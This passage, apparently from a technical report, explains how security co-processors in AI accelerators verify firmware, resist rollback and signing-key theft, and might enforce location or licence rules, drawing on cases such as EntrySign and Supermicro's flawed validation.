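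There is still little evidence that outside review works. Google's review of AMD's firmware shows that a large buyer can check a supplier's firmware in depth, but the two companies were business partners. No state is publicly known to have accepted a rival's security processor because it had inspected the source code. A backdoor may also look like an ordinary mistake, such as a missing check, so inspectors could find the flaw without being able to tell whether it was deliberate.

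#### Helping attackers

Publishing a design lets attackers study it as well as reviewers, but secrecy did not keep attackers out of the Switch's TSEC or Infineon's cryptographic library. Secrecy makes attacks slower and more expensive, which gives some protection to a product with a short life, but it also slows down the people who would report a flaw.

A simple model shows when publication helps. Suppose that defenders find a certain flaw at an average rate of *a* times a year and attackers at a rate of *b*, independently of each other. The chance that attackers find it first within *T* years is

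*b* ÷ (*a* + *b*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *b*)*T*))

With invented discovery rates of 0.2 a year for defenders and 0.1 for attackers, attackers have a 26% chance of finding a given flaw first during a chip's five years of use. If publication doubled both rates, that chance would rise to 32%, because somebody would be more likely to find the flaw while the chip was still in use. If publication doubled the attackers' rate but quadrupled the defenders', the chance would fall to 20%. Openness reduces this risk only if it raises the defenders' rate by a larger factor than the attackers'. The calculation assumes that defenders can fix what they find. They can't fix a finished boot ROM, so a vendor should publish that code well before manufacture.

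The published flaws do not show whether releasing source code helps defenders more than attackers. Since AMD released its source code, outsiders have reported several more flaws. AMD's *SEV-SNP Firmware Vulnerabilities* covers two reported by an outside researcher, one of which could expose data left behind by another customer. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a possible way for someone with physical access to run code on the Secure Processor, which AMD addressed with updates in December 2025. AMD does not say whether the published code helped in either case.

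#### Trade secrets

Vendors also fear that publication will help their competitors. This objection is strong for an entire GPU but weaker for a root of trust. Kelly points out that cryptography is heavily standardised, so companies have to implement the same algorithms, and customers do not choose a GPU for its signature checker. Four competitors share Caliptra, which suggests that they see few commercial secrets in it.

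Some security processors also manage the chip. The firmware on NVIDIA's GSP, for example, handles memory, scheduling and the sharing of a GPU, so its source code could reveal a good deal about NVIDIA's hardware. A vendor could publish the part of the firmware that holds keys and checks signatures and keep the rest closed, provided that the two parts are properly separated.

#### Finding reviewers

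Publishing code does not guarantee that anyone competent will read it. EDK II's network-boot flaw went unnoticed for 18 years, even though the code was open source the entire time. Google's review of AMD's closed firmware was probably more thorough than the review most public code gets, because Google assigned experts to it for months.

OpenTitan has had more success than most projects. Ploix and colleagues could verify its Ibex processor core because the design was public. The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested OpenTitan chips with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and side-channel measurements. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* reports that the work identified vulnerabilities and ways to harden the chip, but doesn't list them. The tests are public, so another laboratory can repeat them. lowRISC's chief executive says in Fraunhofer AISEC's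 *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* that openness achieves its full potential only alongside independent testing.

In May 2026 Caspia Technologies made the largest claim about Caliptra, announcing that its analysis tool had found 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority problems in the published circuit. The one class of problem it described is in how the circuit encodes its internal states, which could make some physical faults more useful to an attacker. This claim needs more caution because Caspia was advertising the tool, and a tool's warning doesn't prove that an attack would work. Still, a company with no special access could examine the whole circuit, and anyone who doubts the result can examine the same files, which would have been impossible with the FSP.

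### From source code to silicon

A buyer can read every line of an open design and still not know whether the chip on the circuit board matches it. The maker could have added a circuit, or the factory could have added one without the maker's knowledge. Buyers have four partial remedies.

#### Reproducible builds

A build is *reproducible* if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. A buyer could compile the published firmware, calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the chip's attestation report. A match would show that the vendor had not added extra code to the official version. It would not reveal a compiler that inserts malicious code if everyone used the same compiler.

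Attestation is also circular, because the chip being checked produces the report. A chip with a hidden circuit could run other firmware while reporting the expected fingerprint. Reproducible builds therefore defend well against a vendor that tampers with its firmware, but not against one that tampers with its hardware. Hardware has no public equivalent of a reproducible build, because outsiders lack the factory's cell libraries and so cannot regenerate the layout.

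#### Imaging sampled chips

A laboratory can grind a chip down layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the intended layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this on four chips with features of 28 to 90 nanometres. One team made 40 small changes to the layout files, and another searched for places where the files and the real chips differed. The second team found 37 of the changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also had about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells.

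Caliptra is of a similar size, so imaging one whole block looks feasible. But leading AI accelerators have features much finer than 28 nanometres, and the laboratory needs the chip's layout, which its maker normally keeps secret. A factory can also change a transistor's behaviour by altering its impurities without moving any wires, and ordinary images may not show this.

The method destroys the chip, so the buyer can examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips is altered, a random sample of *n* chips has about a (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of including none of the altered ones. With 1% altered, a sample of 100 would miss them all 37% of the time, and the buyer would need to destroy 299 chips to lower that to 5%. If only one chip in 10,000 were altered, to target one particular victim, a sample of 100 would have a 1% chance of including it. The buyer also has to choose the sample, since a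 dishonest supplier would send clean chips.

Silicon is partly transparent to infrared light, so an inspector can photograph the circuit from behind without destroying the chip. The pictures can reveal a large unexpected block, but they are too coarse to show individual transistors in a modern chip.

#### Programmable logic

A *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the owner configures after purchase. A buyer could load a published security processor design onto an ordinary FPGA. The chip's manufacturer would not know in advance which design the buyer would load or which cells would store the keys, so it would struggle to plant a backdoor aimed at that design.

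The buyer would still have to trust the FPGA's own configuration circuits, which are usually closed. In 2020 researchers broke the encryption that protects the configuration of a widely used family of Xilinx FPGAs. The fault was in the silicon, so no update could repair it. A board could carry an FPGA as an external root of trust, but its connection to the GPU would be exposed to tampering. FPGAs are also slower and larger than fixed circuits with the same function, so one would be a poor replacement for the processors inside a GPU that manage memory and encrypt data at high speed.

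#### Comparing processors from several makers

A buyer could give the same task to processors from different manufacturers and compare the answers. An open design makes this easier because several manufacturers can produce the same design. Suppose that each of three manufacturers has an independent 10% chance of having planted a backdoor, and that all altered chips would give the same false answer. A single unaltered chip is enough to reveal a disagreement, so the false answer goes unnoticed only if all three chips are altered, which has a 0.1% chance. If the system must keep running by accepting the majority answer, two altered chips are enough to make it accept the false one, and the chance of at least two being altered is 2.8%.

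These figures assume that the chips are independent. Three factories that make the same published design will all reproduce its mistakes. Using three different designs costs more, and their answers may disagree for harmless reasons. Comparing answers also cannot expose a chip that answers correctly while leaking its key by radio or through small changes in timing. Nor can it detect a compromised random number generator, because random numbers should differ between chips. A designer can instead combine the random numbers from all three chips. The result is unpredictable if at least one chip has not been compromised and the others cannot adjust their numbers to match that chip's.

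On some Hopper boards, the external controller and the FSP both check the FSP's firmware. This limited cross-check does not protect against malicious firmware that NVIDIA itself has signed, because both would accept the signature.

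## Signed firmware updates

An NVIDIA GPU also checks for NVIDIA's signature before it accepts a firmware update. Updates let a vendor repair most flaws outside the boot ROM in chips it has already sold. But an attacker who gets a chip to accept malicious firmware takes over the security co-processor without needing a bug in the genuine code. The security of every chip of a given model therefore depends on how the vendor signs updates and how the chip checks them.

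### From build to running code

| Step | What happens | Attack it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The vendor compiles the firmware and calculates a fingerprint of the file | Altering the file while keeping its signature |
| Sign | The vendor signs the fingerprint with a private key | Passing off other firmware as the vendor's |
| Deliver | The file travels to the server by any route | None, because the later steps assume an unsafe route |
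| Copy | The chip copies the file into memory that the host cannot write to | Swapping the file after the check |
| Check | The chip recalculates the fingerprint and checks the key and signature | Running altered or unsigned firmware |
| Compare versions | The chip compares the firmware's version number with a stored counter | Reinstalling old, vulnerable firmware |
| Record and start | The chip stores the new fingerprint for attestation, then runs the firmware | Hiding from customers which firmware is running |

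NVIDIA computes the fingerprint with SHA-384, a hash function that turns a file of any size into a 384-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint, so signing the fingerprint is as good as signing the whole file.

In RSA, the signature method NVIDIA uses here, the vendor turns a fingerprint *h* into a signature *s* with a private number *d*. The chip checks the signature with two public numbers, *e* and *N*:

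*s* = *h*ᵈ mod *N*

the signature is valid if *s*ᵉ mod *N* = *h*

With the toy values *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a fingerprint of 4 gets the signature 16, because 4⁷ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. The chip divides 16³ (4,096) by 33, gets a remainder of 4, which matches the file's fingerprint, and accepts the file. If an attacker changed the file so that its fingerprint became 5, the same signature would fail. Real signatures also add padding to the fingerprint. NVIDIA's *N* is about 3,000 bits long, so ordinary computers cannot work out *d* from the public numbers.

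#### NVIDIA's boot message

NVIDIA usually ships the GSP's firmware with its driver, so a new driver release can bring new firmware. At start-up, the driver puts the firmware in ordinary system memory and sends the FSP a message. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the message contains the address of the GSP's first program, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA-3K public key and an RSA-3K signature. The host, which may be hostile, supplies both the firmware and the message.

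If the FSP checked only that these items matched one another, an attacker could pass the check by signing their own firmware with their own private key and sending the matching public key. The chip therefore has to compare the supplied key with something the attacker cannot change, usually a hash of the genuine key stored in the boot ROM or in fuses. It also has to calculate the firmware's fingerprint itself instead of relying on the one in the message. The Linux documentation describes the check against the supplied key, but not how the FSP establishes that the key is NVIDIA's.

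The host can also write to the memory that holds the image, so it could swap the image after the signature check. Gu and colleagues report that the FSP copies the image before verifying its signature. As long as the host cannot write to the copy, it cannot change the firmware between the check and execution. The GSP's first program likewise copies the main firmware, GSP-RM, into GPU memory before checking it.

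#### Caliptra's published checks

Caliptra's documentation does explain how the chip recognises the vendor's key. The vendor supplies a list of its keys with the firmware, and the chip's fuses hold a hash of that list. In its boot ROM specification, CHIPS Alliance describes these checks:

- The boot ROM hashes the supplied list and compares the result with the fuses.
- It confirms that the key in use is on the list and that no fuse marks the key as revoked.
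- It checks the signatures of both the vendor and the chip's owner on a short header.
- It checks a table of contents against a hash in the header, and each program against a hash in the table.
- It compares the firmware's version number with the counter in the fuses.

The signatures cover only the header, but the hashes extend that protection to every program. A cloud company that owns the chip has to approve the vendor's firmware before the chip will run it. The vendor's key list has room for four elliptic-curve keys, so if somebody steals one, the vendor can have a fuse burned to revoke it and sign with the next.

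#### The new attestation value

The chip records the firmware's fingerprint before running it, so the firmware cannot falsify its own entry. Because an update changes the fingerprint, a customer who checks it against old reference values would reject an up-to-date chip. The vendor therefore has to publish new values with each release. NVIDIA publishes them in reference files, which it signs under a separate certificate chain.

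Updates that take effect without a restart complicate the record. Suppose a chip moved from version A to B and then to C, and B turns out to have a serious flaw. Somebody might have exploited B and left behind altered data that C still uses. To deal with this, CHIPS Alliance (2024) specifies a cumulative record, which Caliptra extends at each update:

*new record* = H(*old record*, *fingerprint of the new firmware*)

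The chip uses a hash function to keep a record of its firmware updates. A chip that went from version A to B to C ends up with a different record from one that went straight from A to C. The customer receives the record and a list of the updates, and can recalculate the record from the list. If somebody removed B from the list, the result would not match the chip's record. The record starts again whenever the machine loses power.

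### Rollback protection

A signature stays valid after the vendor discovers a flaw in the firmware it covers, so an attacker could reinstall an old version. With *rollback protection*, the chip rejects firmware older than a minimum version, which is set by a counter that cannot be lowered. If the counter is at 7, the chip rejects version 6 despite its valid signature and accepts version 7 or later. The counter is often made of fuses, because a burned fuse cannot be restored. The version number has to be in the signed part of the firmware, or an attacker could relabel version 6 as version 7.

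This security version is separate from the ordinary release number. OpenTitan's *Manifest Format*, for example, defines one field for the security version and others for the major and minor release. A vendor can publish several releases with the same security version, and operators can switch freely between them. The vendor raises the security version only when it wants to block all older releases.

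Rollback protection is especially important on a rented GPU because the driver that supplies the GSP's firmware runs inside the customer's virtual machine, so a malicious customer could try to load firmware from an old driver package. NVIDIA lists reinstalling old software among the threats it addresses, but the Linux documentation does not describe a version check in the FSP's boot sequence.

Raising the counter too early can leave servers without working firmware. Suppose an operator installs version 7 on 10,000 servers and the counter goes up to 7 at the first start. If version 7 then crashes on one model of circuit board, the servers with that board cannot return to version 6 and have to wait for version 8. If a server's backup copy is still version 6 and its main copy becomes corrupted, the chip will reject the backup too, and the server will have nothing to run. It is safer to install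 version 7, run it for a while, replace the backup and only then raise the counter, although an attacker can still reinstall version 6 until the counter goes up.

CHIPS Alliance requires each Caliptra counter to reach at least 64 and expects vendors to raise it sparingly. A vendor that raised a 64-step counter every month would use it up in a little over five years. Chipmakers can turn off the rollback check with another fuse, for example if a separate controller on the board manages versions. Caliptra includes that setting in its measurements, so a customer can tell whether the check is off.

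Like Intel's CSME, Caliptra ties some of its keys to the security version. If *K*(*v*) is the key for version *v*, then

*K*(*v*) = F(*K*(*v* + 1))

where F is a function that nobody can practically reverse. Version 7 can calculate the key for version 6 and read the data that version 6 stored, but version 6 cannot calculate the key for version 7. Even if an attacker gets old firmware to run, it cannot decrypt secrets protected with a newer version's key.

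### How signing has failed

#### A weak signature scheme in AMD processors

*Microcode* is a low-level program inside a processor that controls how it carries out some instructions. AMD can patch it after sale, and the processor checks AMD's signature on each patch. Google researchers found a flaw in this check, which they named EntrySign. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that AMD used the wrong kind of function to calculate the patch's fingerprint. AMD used CMAC, which lets two parties who share a secret key detect changes to their messages. CMAC is not designed to resist someone who has the key, who can construct different messages with the same result. An attacker with the key could therefore make a false patch that matched a genuine signature.

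Every processor needed the key to check firmware updates, so extracting it from one chip would compromise all the others that used it. The key from an old Zen 1 processor was an example published in a NIST standard, and AMD reused it until at least Zen 4.

AMD gave the flaw a severity score of 7.2. An attacker needs administrator rights on the server, which a dishonest cloud administrator already has. With those rights, the attacker could load microcode that breaks the protection of confidential virtual machines, including those that hold a GPU's session keys. The flaw did not affect the GPU's own firmware checks. A microcode patch lasts only until the CPU loses power. MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (June 2025) repeated AMD's statement that it had received no reports of attacks.

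AMD replaced CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updated the firmware of the AMD Secure Processor, which now installs the new check before the main cores can load a patch. In this case, the security co-processor made it possible to repair a flaw elsewhere on the chip.

#### Faulty validation in Supermicro servers

Supermicro, a server maker, used a sound signature method in its baseboard management controllers but applied it to the wrong data. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) explains that each firmware image contained a list of the parts its signature covered, and the controller relied on that list when it checked the signature. An attacker could change the list so that the signature still matched while the controller installed unsigned code. Caliptra's signed header contains a hash of its table of contents, so the boot ROM detects any change to the table.

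NVIDIA's offensive security team found the first of these flaws, which Supermicro disclosed in January 2025. Researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, then bypassed the fix, found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, and bypassed the next fixes too. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that Supermicro closed the flaws in January 2026, after three rounds of patches. The earlier fixes added restrictions on the list but still allowed other harmful arrangements. The final fixes allow the important signed parts only in set positions.

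Supermicro gave the two flaws disclosed in September 2025 a severity score of 7.2 and knew of no attacks using them. An attacker needs administrator access to the management controller, but can then take lasting control of it and potentially of the server's operating system. On one board, the attack also bypassed Supermicro's root of trust feature, which checked only the first part of the controller's start-up. The researchers could also reinstall old firmware on that board.

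The attackers did not obtain Supermicro's signing key, and the FSP in an NVIDIA GPU would still have rejected firmware without NVIDIA's signature. Ivanov notes that Supermicro kept using the same signing keys after the final fixes. The old, vulnerable images therefore still have valid signatures, and only the new rules about positions keep the controllers from accepting them.

#### Certificates stolen from NVIDIA

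In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA. It later leaked two certificates that NVIDIA used to sign drivers and other programs, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*. Other attackers used the certificates to make malware look like genuine NVIDIA software. They had expired in 2014 and 2018, but TechPowerUp reports that Windows still accepted them for drivers. A security consultant quoted in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) expected Microsoft to revoke them soon.

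The stolen certificates put Windows PCs at risk. None of these reports mentions a stolen key for GPU firmware, and one of the thieves' demands suggests they did not have one. Venafi quotes their demand that NVIDIA release new firmware for its 30-series graphics cards to remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining. If they could have signed firmware themselves, they would have had less need to ask. This is weak evidence, because even with a key, they would have had to write the firmware.

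Expiry dates would be even less useful in a boot ROM, which usually has no trustworthy clock. The chip needs another way to invalidate a key, such as Caliptra's revocation fuses. Until someone burns the right fuse, the chip will keep accepting firmware signed with the stolen key.

### The signing key as a single point of failure

All chips of a model usually accept firmware signed with the same vendor key, so an attacker who steals that key could sign firmware for all of them. Vendors can keep the key in a hardware security module, but an intruder who controls the computer that sends signing requests to the module can get malicious firmware signed without stealing the key.

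If someone steals the key that signs firmware, attestation can limit the damage, provided NVIDIA signs its reference values with a different key. The forged firmware's fingerprint would not match any of those values, so a customer who checked the attestation report should still reject the GPU. A thief with both keys could defeat this check too.

A vendor can also require several people to approve each update. Suppose that five people each hold a key and the chip needs signatures from three of them. If each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that an attacker gets at least three is

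10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five keys are stolen. They add up to about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key.

Signers' keys can be lost as well as stolen, so the next table also gives each key an independent 5% chance of being lost.

| Signatures required | Chance of a forged update | Chance that the vendor can no longer sign |
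|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring all five signatures gives the best protection against theft, but losing one key would end updates for every chip that depends on it.

In practice, the keys may not be independent. If all five signers use the same model of security module, one flaw like the one in Infineon's cryptographic library could expose every key. If they all work for one company, a manager could order them all to sign. If they sign whatever file the company's build server gives them, an intruder on that server could get genuine signatures on malicious firmware. If a shared failure like these has a 1% chance, the total chance of a forged update rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and adding more signers barely reduces it. If the build is reproducible, the signers can avoid relying on one build server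 by each compiling the source code and comparing the results.

Caliptra's two signatures divide control of firmware updates between the vendor and the chip's owner, so a thief who has only the vendor's key cannot update a cloud company's chips. The signatures do not protect a customer from the cloud company itself, which holds the owner's key. Either party can also block an urgent fix by refusing to sign.

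### Public logs of released firmware

A valid signature does not prove that other customers received the same firmware. Someone who controls the signing key could sign a special version for one target. A public log makes this harder to hide. The vendor adds a cryptographic hash of each release to the log, nobody can remove entries unnoticed, and customers reject firmware that is not listed. Some web browsers require similar logs for website certificates.

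These logs usually combine their entries in a tree of hashes. For four releases with fingerprints *h*₁ to *h*₄, the value at the top of the tree is

*root* = H(H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄))

To prove that the third release is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄ and H(*h*₁, *h*₂). The customer combines these with *h*₃ and checks that the result matches the root. The proof needs only about 20 values for a log with a million entries. Changing an old entry would change the root.

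Customers also need to know that everyone else sees the same root. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could show one victim a separate log. Independent organisations can prevent this by recording the roots they receive and comparing them.

A customer's software currently gets the reference values for an NVIDIA GPU from NVIDIA's service, and the customer has to trust that service to give everyone the same values. With a public log, outsiders could notice an unexpected release, but they could not tell what the release did without the source code and a reproducible build.

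### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Someone with a large enough quantum computer could calculate an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from the public key and use it to forge updates. Chip designers have to prepare for this early because a chip may stay in use for many years, and they cannot add a new signature method to its boot ROM once it is made. The Linux documentation lists only RSA-3K for the GSP's boot message. NVIDIA might be able to change that check by updating the FSP's firmware, but it could not change how the boot ROM checks the FSP's own firmware.

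Caliptra requires both an elliptic-curve signature and a post-quantum one, so a forger would have to break both methods. For the post-quantum signature, Caliptra first supported LMS and later added ML-DSA-87 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). The boot ROM for version 2.1 supports both post-quantum methods, and fuses determine which one a chip uses.

| Method in Caliptra | Public key | Signature | Designed to resist quantum computers |
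|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve (P-384) | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | No |
| LMS | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes | Yes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | Yes |

LMS relies only on the security of a hash function, which researchers understand well, but each key can make only a limited number of signatures. Caliptra's version uses a tree with 15 levels, which allows 2¹⁵, or 32,768, signatures, plenty for firmware releases. Using the same position in the tree twice could let an attacker forge another signature. A vendor could do this by accident if it restored its signing computer from an old backup. ML-DSA has no such limit, but its keys and signatures are larger.

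OpenTitan's first chip also combines two methods, an elliptic-curve signature and SLH-DSA, according to the project's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, as LMS does, but the signer does not have to track which one-time keys have been used.

### Recovery from a failed update

Updates can fail without an attack, for example if the machine loses power while writing the new firmware. The US guideline NIST SP 800-193 covers such failures as well as attacks. CHIPS Alliance summarises the guideline's principles as protection, detection and recovery. A device should accept only authenticated updates, detect corrupted firmware or settings, and be able to restore an authentic version.

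Caliptra's core checks its own firmware at every start and notifies the rest of the chip if the check fails. It leaves recovery to a companion subsystem or to a separate controller on the board. CHIPS Alliance argues that this division does not weaken security, because an attacker with physical access can easily block recovery wherever it takes place. With the companion subsystem, the boot ROM signals that it is ready for a recovery image and receives one through a dedicated interface. The ROM then validates the image and either starts it or reports a failure.

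A recovery image needs the same signature and version checks as any other firmware, or attackers could use recovery to bypass those checks. The code that receives the image also needs careful review. The permanent flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra X1 was in its recovery mode.

The GSP is fairly easy to recover because the driver supplies its firmware at start-up. If a new version fails, the operator can install a different driver if rollback protection permits it. Firmware that the GPU needs before the driver loads is harder to replace, so it requires a backup copy or a working controller on the board that can restore it.

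### The delay between a fix and its installation

A fix does not protect a server until the operator installs it, and for EntrySign this took a long time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Google reports the flaw to AMD |
| December 2024 | AMD gives server makers the first fixes |
| 21 January 2025 | A Google researcher points out that a computer maker has revealed the fix |
| 3 February 2025 | AMD and Google disclose the flaw |
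| 5 March 2025 | Google publishes details and tools |
| 7 April 2025 | AMD adds Zen 5 to the list of affected processors |
| 6 April 2026 | Ubuntu publishes guidance for servers that still lack the fix |

AMD had its first fixes ready in less than three months, but each manufacturer then had to prepare its own version, as with the EDK II flaw. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug* reported that at first only MSI offered new firmware, and only for some boards. Sharing a fix with many companies also makes a leak more likely. ASUS mentioned this fix on a download page about two weeks before the planned disclosure. An attacker who obtains a fix early can compare it with the old firmware to locate the flaw.

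A server that misses one update may be unable to install later ones. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that servers without the new board firmware cannot verify AMD's newer microcode patches, which use a different signature format. On these servers, an updated Linux kernel loads the last compatible patch, from October 2025. With an older kernel, the server may run the much older microcode in its board firmware and lose other security fixes.

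Caliptra can shorten the delay by replacing its firmware without restarting the machine. This works only if the signing keys and the first program that runs after the boot ROM stay the same. The operator also has to save the new version to permanent storage, or the old one will return at the next restart.

AMD's attestation report lets a confidential virtual machine check that the EntrySign fix is installed, and AMD's May 2026 bulletin lists attestation values for its fixes. But if only 60% of a cloud company's servers have an update, a customer who insists on it cannot use the other 40%. Customers who need that capacity may accept the old version for a while, which gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

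## Co-processors that enforce rules on the chip's owner

Owners decide what their accelerators run, so they can leave a firmware fix uninstalled for months. Several proposals would take away part of that control by having a security co-processor report the chip's location, require a valid licence or check what the chip computes. The co-processor would then enforce rules on behalf of a government or a treaty partner, and it would have to resist attacks by the owner, who has physical access to it.

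### What each new duty requires

Checking a chip's location is the simplest of these duties. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its identity key and returns it, and the landmark measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after *t* seconds,

*distance* ≤ 300,000 km per second × *t* ÷ 2

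A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, that would rule out Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since a busy network can also cause the delay.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) note in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that this delay-based location check requires only that the chip can reliably prove its identity. The check usually narrows the chip's location to a country. The chip could also measure the delay itself and report only that it is in a permitted area.

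An *operating licence* is a signed file that allows a chip to work until a certain date. To enforce it, the co-processor needs the issuer's public key, a clock that the owner cannot turn back, and the power to stop the chip. Petrie and colleagues point out that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch. The owner controls which messages reach the chip, so they could block an order to stop, but they cannot create a renewal without the issuer's signature. Petrie and Aarne think manufacturers might be able to add a licence check to existing accelerators through a firmware update.

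Reporting workloads requires much more access. In one scheme that Petrie and colleagues describe, each chip signs a receipt for the computing it contributed to a result. If three chips contribute 4, 5 and 6 units to a model, the system can combine their receipts into a statement that the model took fewer than 20 units, without revealing the exact figures. To prove that it has not trained a large model, a developer has to account for all its chips' time. If a data centre can perform 100 units of computing in a month and its receipts cover only 90, a secret training run could have used up to 10.

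| Duty | What the co-processor needs | Can it stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Report location | An identity key and a network connection | No |
| Enforce location | The same, plus control over whether the chip works | Yes |
| Enforce a licence | The issuer's public key, a reliable clock and control over whether the chip works | Yes |
| Report workloads | Counters, or the data and instructions that pass through the chip | No |
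| Act as a guarantee processor | Potentially all of these | If its rules allow |

Even full access would not reveal what a user intends to do with a result. A search for security holes looks the same on the chip whether the user wants to fix or exploit them.

### The flexHEG proposal

The guarantee processor described earlier is the central part of *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues developed it on the assumption that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that rival states would then need to check each other's promises without seeing each other's models. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, whose design would be public and which would monitor and encrypt the data going in and out.

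States could use security co-processors only to verify claims, and deal with violations by ordinary diplomatic or legal means. Alternatively, the co-processor could enforce rules by blocking a forbidden training run. The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states that must all sign any change. The co-processor could also stop the chip from running if the owner had not installed an update within, say, three months. That would solve the problem of unpatched servers, but the owner could no longer refuse an update and keep using the chip.

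The proposal includes a simple model of whether states would keep such an agreement. In this model, an agreement would be stable if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed, saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and did not value victory at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. As a rough calculation, if the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, breaking it is worth about 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.01, almost the same as keeping it. If faster detection cut the chance of winning to 50%, breaking it would be worth only 0.68. By this reasoning, verification can keep an agreement stable without any power to disable chips, if it is fast.

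Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing could invite serious abuse. They suggest a *baseline ruleset* as one safeguard, a kind of bill of rights that would let small clusters keep working after a licence had expired. But owners could not be forced to update the baseline, so a loophole in it might be permanent.

David Dalrymple, who devised the original concept, wanted rules limiting all future rules, so that nobody could later add a secret switch or a duty to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, judge that this is probably not feasible in early versions. An owner who accepts a device that only verifies claims would therefore have to trust whoever signs its updates not to add enforcement later. Petrie and colleagues suggest leaving out forced updates.

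### The owner as the attacker

Confidential computing relies on the cloud company not to spend months attacking its own hardware. That assumption fails if the co-processor restricts the company itself. Petrie and Aarne distinguish several settings:

| Setting | Attacker | Possible resources | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A company that wants to avoid detection | A few trusted employees | Whistleblowers and inspections |
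| Verifying a treaty | A state that cheats in secret | Hundreds of specialists | Foreign intelligence and inspections |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state that breaks it openly | Thousands of experts | The time and cost of altering each chip |

They cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped cheat on emissions tests, as an example of what a company can do in secret. A state could go further and help design the chip, which would give it a chance to plant a weakness.

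An attacker who wants to steal a model may need to defeat only one chip, but a state trying to escape a licensing system might have to alter every accelerator it uses. If a physical attack cost $10,000 per chip, freeing 100,000 chips would cost $1 billion, which might deter a state. A firmware flaw would remove that deterrent, because the same attack would work on every chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) predicts that determined states could get around both built-in and separate mechanisms until research makes substantial progress.

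An enclosure used for verification only has to retain traces of tampering for an inspector to find, but one used for enforcement has to disable the chip before the owner can get in. Petrie and colleagues would keep this self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

A licence system cannot be isolated in this way because it has to receive renewals from outside. This makes it a target for attackers who are not trying to escape the rules, such as a hostile state that wants to stop a rival's data centres. Suppose that licences last 90 days, their expiry dates are spread evenly, and each chip renews on the last day. An attacker who knocked out the renewal service for nine days would stop a tenth of the chips. If every chip renewed 45 days early, the service would have to be down for more than 45 days before any chip stopped. However, a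 stolen chip with a fresh licence could work for up to 90 days after the theft. Longer licences would let honest owners withstand longer outages, but they would also let smugglers use stolen chips for longer.

Petrie and Aarne also warn that a state that had planted a backdoor in the system might use it to secretly introduce small errors into a rival's AI development, much as the Stuxnet malware covertly damaged Iranian centrifuges.

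### NVIDIA's objection

In August 2025, NVIDIA published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, soon after China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors. NVIDIA argued that GPUs should never contain a hardware function that lets someone other than the owner disable them.

NVIDIA's GPUs run in MRI machines, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars as well as in AI data centres. Engineers protect such systems with several layers of defence so that no single failure can bring them down. A kill switch would bypass all the layers at once, and anyone who found a flaw in it or stole its keys could use it against every owner. If the switch were in the silicon, nobody could remove it. Governments and industry worked together to eliminate Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in CPUs, whereas a law requiring kill switches would make companies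 add a vulnerability on purpose.

The flaws in Intel's, AMD's and NVIDIA's security processors, described earlier, support this argument because a disabling function would depend on the same kind of engineering.

NVIDIA's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government decrypt them with keys held in escrow. Researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it, and NVIDIA argues that the government's access alone was enough to undermine users' confidence. Two details strengthen the comparison. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could evade the escrow and keep the encryption, so the people the government most wanted to monitor could escape monitoring while everyone else still bore the risk. The government also divided each key between two agencies, but this did not reassure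 buyers who distrusted the government as a whole. A kill switch in AI chips could fail the same way if smugglers learned to defeat it and honest customers could not remove it.

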